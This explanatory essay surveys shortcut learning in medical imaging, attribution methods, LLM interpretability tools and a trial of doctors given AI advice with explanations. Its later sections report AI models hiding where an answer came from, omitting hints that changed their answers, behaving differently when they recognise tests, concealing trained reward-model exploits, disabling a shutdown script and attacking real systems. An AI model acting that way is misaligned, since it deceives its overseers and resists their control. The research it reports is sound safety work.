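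Testing a network at other hospitals can expose shortcuts, but some shortcuts work there too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a drain at any hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, since nobody has treated them yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex almost perfectly, even at unfamiliar hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network can score above chance at both by recognising men.

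### Shortcuts in newer medical models

The problem persists in foundation models, large networks trained on a broad collection of images, which many current systems adapt to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten such models for microscope images of tissue. The models' internal features identified the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these features got the cancer type wrong, the mistakes were often traceable to images of other cancers from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later evaluation of 20 models by another group found none fully robust to such differences.

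Chest X-ray models also retain information about the scanner and institution an image came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier given only the models' internal features identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 86% accuracy and the institution, out of 37, with 47% accuracy. This shows that the information is there, but not that a diagnosis depends on it. *RoentMod* (2025) comes closer to showing that by using computer-edited X-rays. Several models meant to detect one disease responded to signs of a different one, and adding edited images to the training data removed this shortcut.

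The evidence that current models use chest drains is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, and found signs that it used drains in its later layers. But its AUC was only 0.028 higher with drains than without. The data were also poor. Three of the five images they checked by eye had a drain despite a "no drain" label, and one dataset included an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

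Not every network does worse at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on patients from Stanford and Hanoi. For the diseases that the NIH and Stanford had in common, one network's average AUC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. For those that the NIH and Hanoi had in common, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, though the Hanoi labels were probably more accurate. The cut-off scores above which the network reported a disease transferred much less well. It detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, even though it still ranked the patients there fairly well.

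General-purpose models can take shortcuts by using clues in a question's text instead of the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave leading models of the time 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the accompanying image. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Its score without the image fell to 20% when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so it had apparently been using clues in the options. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but the questions still have this flaw. *MedQA-MM* (2026) offers a revised set of medical image questions, which it describes as having fewer shortcuts rather than none.

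### How attribution methods score an input

Researchers often use feature attribution to check whether a network is using a shortcut. Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to one output. For an X-ray, the inputs are pixels, and software displays the scores as a heatmap called a saliency map. Attribution methods differ in how they define an input's contribution.

A gradient map measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The software runs the X-ray through the network and then works backwards from the output, as in training, but it continues back to the pixels and doesn't change the weights. A decisive pixel can score close to zero, because when the predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1, a small change to any one pixel barely affects it.

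Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image. The software blends the baseline into the X-ray in small steps, calculates the gradient at each step, averages the results, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its brightness in the X-ray and in the baseline. For an X-ray *x* and a baseline *x*′, the score of pixel *j* is

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

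where α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all X-ray). The scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that averages over many real X-rays as baselines.

A simpler method is to cover part of the image, run the network again and record how far the output falls. But something has to replace the covered part, and a black rectangle may itself affect the output because the training images contained none.

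Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP, a popular method based on them, treats the inputs as the players. It starts with none of the patient's inputs, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. Since the result depends on the order, it averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_j^{\pi}\cup\{j\}\big) - v\big(P_j^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

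Here π is one of the *n*! orders of the *n* inputs, *P* is the set of inputs that come before *j* in that order, and *v* is the model's average output when those inputs have the patient's values and the rest come from other patients. The 46 inputs of the pneumonia data would produce about 70 trillion combinations, so the software evaluates only a sample of them. For images, it usually hides whole blocks of pixels.

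### One X-ray with three sets of scores

Suppose a network outputs 1 if an X-ray contains a lung opacity (a pale patch that can indicate pneumonia), a hospital marker, or both, and 0 otherwise. This patient's X-ray contains both.

| Calculation | Score for the opacity | Score for the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the X-ray | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Add it to an empty image | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
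| Average over both orders (Shapley) | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |

The gradient methods need a rule that also works for values between 0 and 1. One such rule is *f* = *a* + *b* − *ab*, where *a* is the strength of the opacity and *b* is the strength of the marker. The slope for the opacity is 1 − *b*, which is zero when the marker is fully present, so the gradient map gives the opacity a score of zero, as removal does. Integrated gradients raises *a* and *b* together from 0 to 1, so the slope falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, the same as the Shapley value.

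All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. Removal shows that this patient's result would be the same without the marker. Adding the marker to an empty image shows that it can produce a positive result by itself. A hospital needs to know this because every healthy patient with that marker will get a false alarm. The Shapley value divides the credit equally, and a doctor would be wrong to take 0.5 to mean that the output would halve without the marker.

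SHAP's scores also depend on the comparison images. If SHAP fills in the missing inputs from other X-rays taken at the same hospital, and all of them have the marker, the output is always 1. There is then no difference in output to divide between the opacity and the marker, so both score zero. A hospital that used its own X-rays for comparison could therefore overlook the marker.

### Sanity checks and disagreements

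In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the heatmaps. A heatmap that explains the trained network should change drastically. Plain gradient maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly did. Such maps largely trace the edges of objects, so they can look convincing even when the network's weights are random.

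Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. Chapagai and colleagues' heatmaps passed it, yet in the cases they compared with radiologists, the brightest point fell on the diseased area only 58% of the time for one network and 38% for the other, while the radiologists managed 89%.

Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. The data scientists they surveyed had no principled way to choose between the methods and relied on rules of thumb. Chapagai and colleagues had the same difficulty with X-rays. For one network, SHAP largely agreed with Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the network's last image features, about how strongly the evidence was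 concentrated in the chest. A third method, LIME, agreed only weakly with either. For the other network, SHAP and LIME agreed and Grad-CAM differed.

Some disagreement is unavoidable even with a single method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. For example, a marker and a scanner's image texture may both identify the hospital. Two equally accurate networks could then rely on different cues, and the same ranking for both would be wrong about at least one network.

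### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution score can show what a model would do if an input changed. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

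The idea behind the proof is clearest with a single input. Suppose a patch has a brightness of 0.8 in the X-ray and 0 in the baseline. Network A's output rises steadily from 0.2 at a brightness of 0 to 0.7 at 0.8, and keeps rising. Network B's output also starts at 0.2, but it climbs to 0.9 at a brightness of 0.6 and then falls, passing 0.7 at 0.8. With one input, a complete method must assign it the whole difference in output, so the patch's score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for both networks. Yet making the patch slightly brighter raises A's output and lowers B's.

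Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one can build such pairs for any score and any two kinds of behaviour near the patient's value. Suppose someone uses the score to judge whether the output is rising or falling. Their lowest success rate across all rising models and their lowest across all falling models add up to at most 100%, the total that tossing a coin gives.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient's value with straight-line pieces further away. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not, and the usual methods give the right answer for them.

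The theorem concerns the worst case, so the networks that training produces might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every task. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image tests examined single pixels, whereas a person looking at a heatmap usually judges whole regions.

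DeGrave and colleagues had defended integrated gradients as provably reliable, arguing that it gives importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. The two positions can be reconciled. A pixel that the network ignores everywhere does score zero, but a pixel that scores zero may still affect the output, because its effects at different points between the baseline and the X-ray can cancel out.

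The theorem does not rule out changing the input and running the model again. To learn whether a network uses a watermark, one can vary the watermark's pixels many times and watch the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that for ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the networks that are sensitive to them, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so one needs some idea of which pixels to test.

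### How attribution helped to find the shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues got that idea partly from saliency maps. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. Poor results on outside data had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps suggested what it might be.

The researchers then trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave said that the altered images would typically fool the original COVID-19 detectors, so the alterations included things that the detectors used. The researchers did the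 marker swap last. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, which changes one thing and runs the network again. Because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, DeGrave and colleagues argued that testing such a network on outside data is not enough to justify clinical use, and that explanation methods are also needed.

Heatmaps are less helpful when a shortcut isn't confined to one part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative X-rays in a widely available COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, including the lungs, so a heatmap centred on the lungs could look reassuring even if the network was responding to sharpness.

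A doctor with one X-ray also has a harder task than a researcher who can compare thousands. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could warn that a finding was wrong, by measuring how strongly each map was concentrated in the chest. For one network, this measure was no better than chance at the NIH and Stanford, and somewhat better in Hanoi. Even in Hanoi, the network's own confidence was more useful. Of the diseases it reported there, 57% were false alarms. Keeping only the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated in the chest reduced this to 50%, while keeping the half in which the network was most confident reduced it to 42%.

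## A large language model examined by its own developers

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. Suppose a hospital pharmacist gives such a model a patient's age, weight and blood results, mentions that a colleague favours half the usual dose of an antibiotic, and asks how much to give. The model recommends half the usual dose. This may be sound advice, because the blood results show weak kidneys, which clear this drug slowly. But the model may have just followed the colleague. Its developers have all its parameters and can record every number it calculated, yet they usually can't tell whether the recommendation came from the blood results or the colleague's opinion.

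Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He has written that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and that the outsiders are right to be concerned.

### What the developers can see

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers. The lists pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, a step called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and simple units called neurons add their own contributions. These intermediate numbers, called activations, differ for every text, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, software picks one, and the process repeats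 with that token added.

Training adjusts the weights much as it did in the pneumonia example, except that the error is in predicting each next token in a huge collection of text. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or other programs rate highly. Developers choose the texts and the rewards, but not what any neuron responds to.

The pneumonia network of 1997 had about 600 weights, and some current language models have more than a trillion. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Even GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Each neuron produces a new value for every token, so a 1,000-token text produces about 300 million values. Software can store and search these values, but nobody knows what most of them represent.

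### Three features in two dimensions

In 2023, OpenAI had its model GPT-4 write short explanations of what makes the neurons in GPT-2 XL respond. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Many neurons appeared to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things.

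*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, proposes that because most features are absent from most texts, a network can store more features than it has neurons and only occasionally mix them up. The researchers call this superposition.

The simplest case has three features, say kidneys, French and chess, and a layer with two neurons. The layer's activations are then a point on a flat surface, and each feature has a direction on that surface. The directions are as far apart as possible when they are at 120 degrees to each other:

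$$v_1 = (1,\,0) \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If a text mentions only kidneys, the activations are (1, 0). To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Kidneys gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. French gives 1 × (−½) + 0 × (√3/2) = −0.5, and so does chess, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. A ReLU unit then turns negative values into zero, so the network recovers only kidneys, at full strength.

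| Features in the text | Activations | Reading for kidneys | Reading for French | Reading for chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Kidneys and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are present, each registers at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, so a tool that examines only this layer could not distinguish text with all three features from text with none.

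These errors matter little if the features are rare. If each of the three appears independently in 5% of texts, about 5% of the texts with at least one of them have more than one. If each appeared in half of all texts, that figure would be 57%, and the network would do better to store two features properly and drop the third.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret here, because the first neuron's value is 1 for kidneys and −0.5 for either French or chess. A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If the layer stored only kidneys and French, at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the two neurons, both neurons would respond to both features, but the features would not interfere with each other. Rotating the coordinates would then separate them completely, which no rotation can do for three features in two dimensions.

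Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles. Any two features therefore interfere far less than in the example. But a question about a patient's drugs involves many features at once, and the small amounts of interference add up.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one concept. Researchers collect the model's activations on texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, then find the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe scores a new text by computing the dot product of the model's activations on it with that direction. This takes little enough compute to run on a great deal of text.

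A probe can find only the concept someone chose to look for, and how well it works depends on the examples used to build it. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that has surveyed these methods, points out that a model might store cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor in different directions, so a probe built from one kind of text could miss the others.

A probe also can't show that the model used the information the probe detects. It might show that the model represented the patient's weak kidneys, but the model could still have followed the colleague. The tests that found traces of the scanner inside X-ray models had the same limit. Researchers can go further with a method called steering, in which they add the concept's direction to the activations, or subtract it, and see whether the answer changes.

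### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without anyone naming them first. It takes in activations from a large collection of text and learns a long list of directions *d*, so that it can rewrite any activation *h* as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m, \qquad f_i \ge 0$$

Its output is the list of strengths *f*, most of them zero. Training penalises both the error in the approximation and the total of the strengths. In the two-neuron layer, the activations (0.5, 0.87) equal kidneys plus French, each at strength 1. They also equal twice kidneys plus twice French plus chess, but those strengths add up to five instead of two, so the correct answer has the lower penalty.

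Someone then has to work out what each direction means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God", though such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection. The list of directions may also lack the concept that matters, and the sum never reproduces the activations exactly.

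Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and their colleagues report that they had expected probes built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but that the probes mostly did not. The team still found the method useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal features for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. A pharmacist would want to know if such a feature showed that the model did not recognise the drug.

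### Circuit tracing

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The method diagrams the steps between a single prompt and the model's response. The researchers first train a substitute for the network's neurons, made of sparse features that are easier to interpret, like those of an autoencoder. They then calculate how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activity of later ones, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

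Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case where interpretability worked well. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. A diagram of the model's internal features showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and that they outweighed the "ends in 92" feature that came from the tool. The model had computed the answer before calling the tool, and its report gave the user the right number but a false impression of where it came from.

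A diagram like this comes close to what the pharmacist needs, but it isn't always available. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The substitute network only approximates the real one, and the method doesn't explain how the attention step selects information. A diagram might therefore show that the colleague's remark influenced the dose without showing why the model drew on that remark rather than on the blood results.

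### Natural language autoencoders

Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing produce numbers or diagrams that trained researchers must interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. Each consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes the activations for a single token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to reproduce the original activations.

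Both copies first practise on summaries of texts that another Claude model has written. Without this start, some early runs degenerated into garbled text. After that, training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and corrects the reconstructor whenever it misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

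Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The practice summaries bring the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished versions reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The method can suggest causes that nobody has thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred from slight, misleading cues that the user spoke Russian. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they then found such examples.

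They also tested the method by auditing a model with a known fault. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the programs that score AI answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Those researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this. An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the common cause of its odd behaviour.

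Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents auditing a model without access to its training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had a natural language autoencoder. Without one, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder helped, but the agents failed at least 85% of the time despite knowing that the model had a hidden fault. The results also depended on the layer used. Autoencoders trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned the scoring programs, while those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault.

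The computation required also limits what the method can do for someone waiting for an answer. Describing every token of a 1,000-token response at just one layer would take about 500,000 tokens of text.

### Why an accurate reconstruction can come from a false description

Training rewards descriptions for helping the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. The two copies could therefore develop a private code that people would misread. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

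A false statement can still help the reconstructor. One description of a text about Korean historical records wrongly named a chronicle that the text never mentioned, but the name pointed to the right country and subject. When the researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. False claims on a related subject helped more than unrelated ones. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

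A description can also omit something important. If the colleague's remark accounted for 2% of the variation in the activations, a description could leave it out and still score 0.98. The verbalizer is a language model, so it may also fill gaps with plausible guesses. Texts about kidneys and antibiotics usually discuss adjusting the dose for kidney function, so the verbalizer could write that the model was making this adjustment even if the activations only represented kidneys and an antibiotic.

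Researchers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, does not call even an implausible description false. A description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe is unlikely to be true of the underlying computation, but the testers could not rule it out.

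Changing the activations gives better evidence. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it would rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a word that fitted the edited plan. For that couplet, at least, the description had captured something the model used. The researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them by other methods before trusting them.

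### The model's own written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, which developers call a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text one token at a time, like any other text, and each later token depends on it, so it can help determine the answer. The answer also depends on activations that never become words, so a pharmacist who reads the chain of thought as a ready-made explanation may be missing part of how the model reached its answer.

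In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning omits something that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and kept the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. If the colleague's remark had determined the pharmacist's dose, these models would usually have given another reason for it.

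A model's explanation can also describe steps that didn't happen. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the one.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a situation as a test, which matters because a model may behave better when it is being watched. Using the natural language autoencoder, they found such signs in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% on a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations.

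These figures depend on descriptions that may be wrong, so the researchers tested whether the measure behaved as expected. They rewrote eleven sets of tests to look more like real use, and in every set the measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. But in a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure detected fewer signs of awareness than the model's own writing contained, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

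The newest models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Written reasoning can still be enough to explain some behaviour. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its chain of thought suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They trusted the explanation because it predicted the effect of changing the prompt. A pharmacist can run the same kind of test by deleting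 the colleague's remark and asking again, ideally several times, since a model's answers vary between attempts.

### Why two teams gave up on full explanation as their main aim

For years, interpretability researchers mainly aimed to reverse-engineer a network completely, by finding all its parts and showing how they combine to produce its behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

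One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had measured progress by how closely the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, but nobody could say what a smaller error would let the team do. It now recommends measuring progress on tasks that stand in for a real safety problem, and trying simple methods first.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests where earlier models had shown some, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering. The researchers were able to show that the reassuring result was wrong even though they had a very incomplete understanding of the model.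 Nanda and his colleagues also argued that very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, which would leave less time for research that only becomes useful much later.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Inspecting activations directly had become more urgent because written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Anthropic also needed to explain past misconduct, including attacks by Claude on real computer systems. In its own assessment of those incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and its audits before release had not shown how severe the problem was.

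*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against this change of course, because researchers who keep only the methods that beat simpler ones on a chosen task will select for performance and stop producing understanding. It faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should keep pursuing basic science, but thinks too many already prefer it.

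### The case for continuing

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that full explanation is more feasible than most researchers had come to believe. Cammarata had helped establish the view that neurons are polysemantic. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, a seemingly arbitrary mixture. He reinterpreted it as a detector of V-shapes. He argued that neurons usually group related things, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples.

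His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the 90% directly with the 1.7% from 2023. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. But this is an easier standard to meet than the one behind the 1.7%, which required a short explanation that predicts over half of a neuron's activity.

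Other researchers have found support for part of the argument by looking at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them respond (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, so it responds to unrelated subjects but makes the same contribution to both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, although most of them represent something related to it.

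A list of what each neuron does would not show how neurons combine. Nanda objects, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning might form part of a dangerous plan when it fires with others. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argue that only a small share of neurons matters at any moment. When they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer of one model and switched off the rest, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

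inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Even 320 neurons per layer adds up to 160,000 neuron values in each layer for a 500-token answer. Software might trace them all, but somebody would still have to reduce the result to something a pharmacist could check in the time available.

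Cammarata replies that explanations constrain each other, like words in a crossword, so mapping the whole network may be easier than studying one part of it. He also thinks a broad concept such as deception is made up of many smaller mechanisms, which a search for a single "deception" feature would miss.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to use a network's structure without requiring a person to understand it. Researchers would record structure as training adds it to a model, and use it to calculate how often the model will fail catastrophically on a given range of inputs. This could reveal failures too rare to appear in any test, and developers could then train the model to reduce them. The method doesn't yet exist for large language models. If it succeeded, it would help a hospital decide whether to use a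 model, but the pharmacist could not tell from a low failure rate whether a particular patient's dose was one of the failures.

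## Doctors given AI advice with and without explanations

A written explanation helps a doctor if it makes good advice easier to tell from bad. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this with 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 exam questions that described a patient and offered five drugs, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), which chose the right drug for 73.4% of the 817 questions in the exam bank. On ten similar questions without advice, the students got 61.7% right.

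For each question, the students divided 100 points among the five drugs by how likely each was to be right. They then saw the AI's advice and divided the points again. About half of them, chosen at random, saw only a recommendation, and the rest also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. One question described a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack, cholesterol a little above target and very high levels of triglycerides, another fat in the blood. The AI put 70% on atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, and 30% on fenofibrate, which works better on triglycerides. The explanation was that cholesterol should come first in a patient at such high risk. A student who did not already know the treatment guidelines could not tell from this explanation whether the reasoning was sound.

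Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of points on the right drug after the advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

### What the average gain hides

The AI was right in 73% of the decisions and wrong in 27%, so the average effect of an explanation was

$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

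For an AI that is right with probability μ, the gain is 6.3μ − 4.9(1 − μ). The gain is zero when μ is 4.9/11.2, or about 44%, and 5.7 points when μ is 95%. These figures assume that the two effects stay the same at every level of accuracy. That is doubtful, because people who often saw the AI fail would probably find its explanations less convincing.

The effect depended heavily on whether the student's first choice had been right.

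| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Hospitals leave the final decision to a doctor largely so that the doctor can overrule the AI when it is wrong. Students who had already chosen the right drug did 14.4 points worse with an explanation when the AI was wrong, and only 0.6 points better when it was right. For these students, the AI would therefore have to be right more than 96% of the time for its explanations to help on average.

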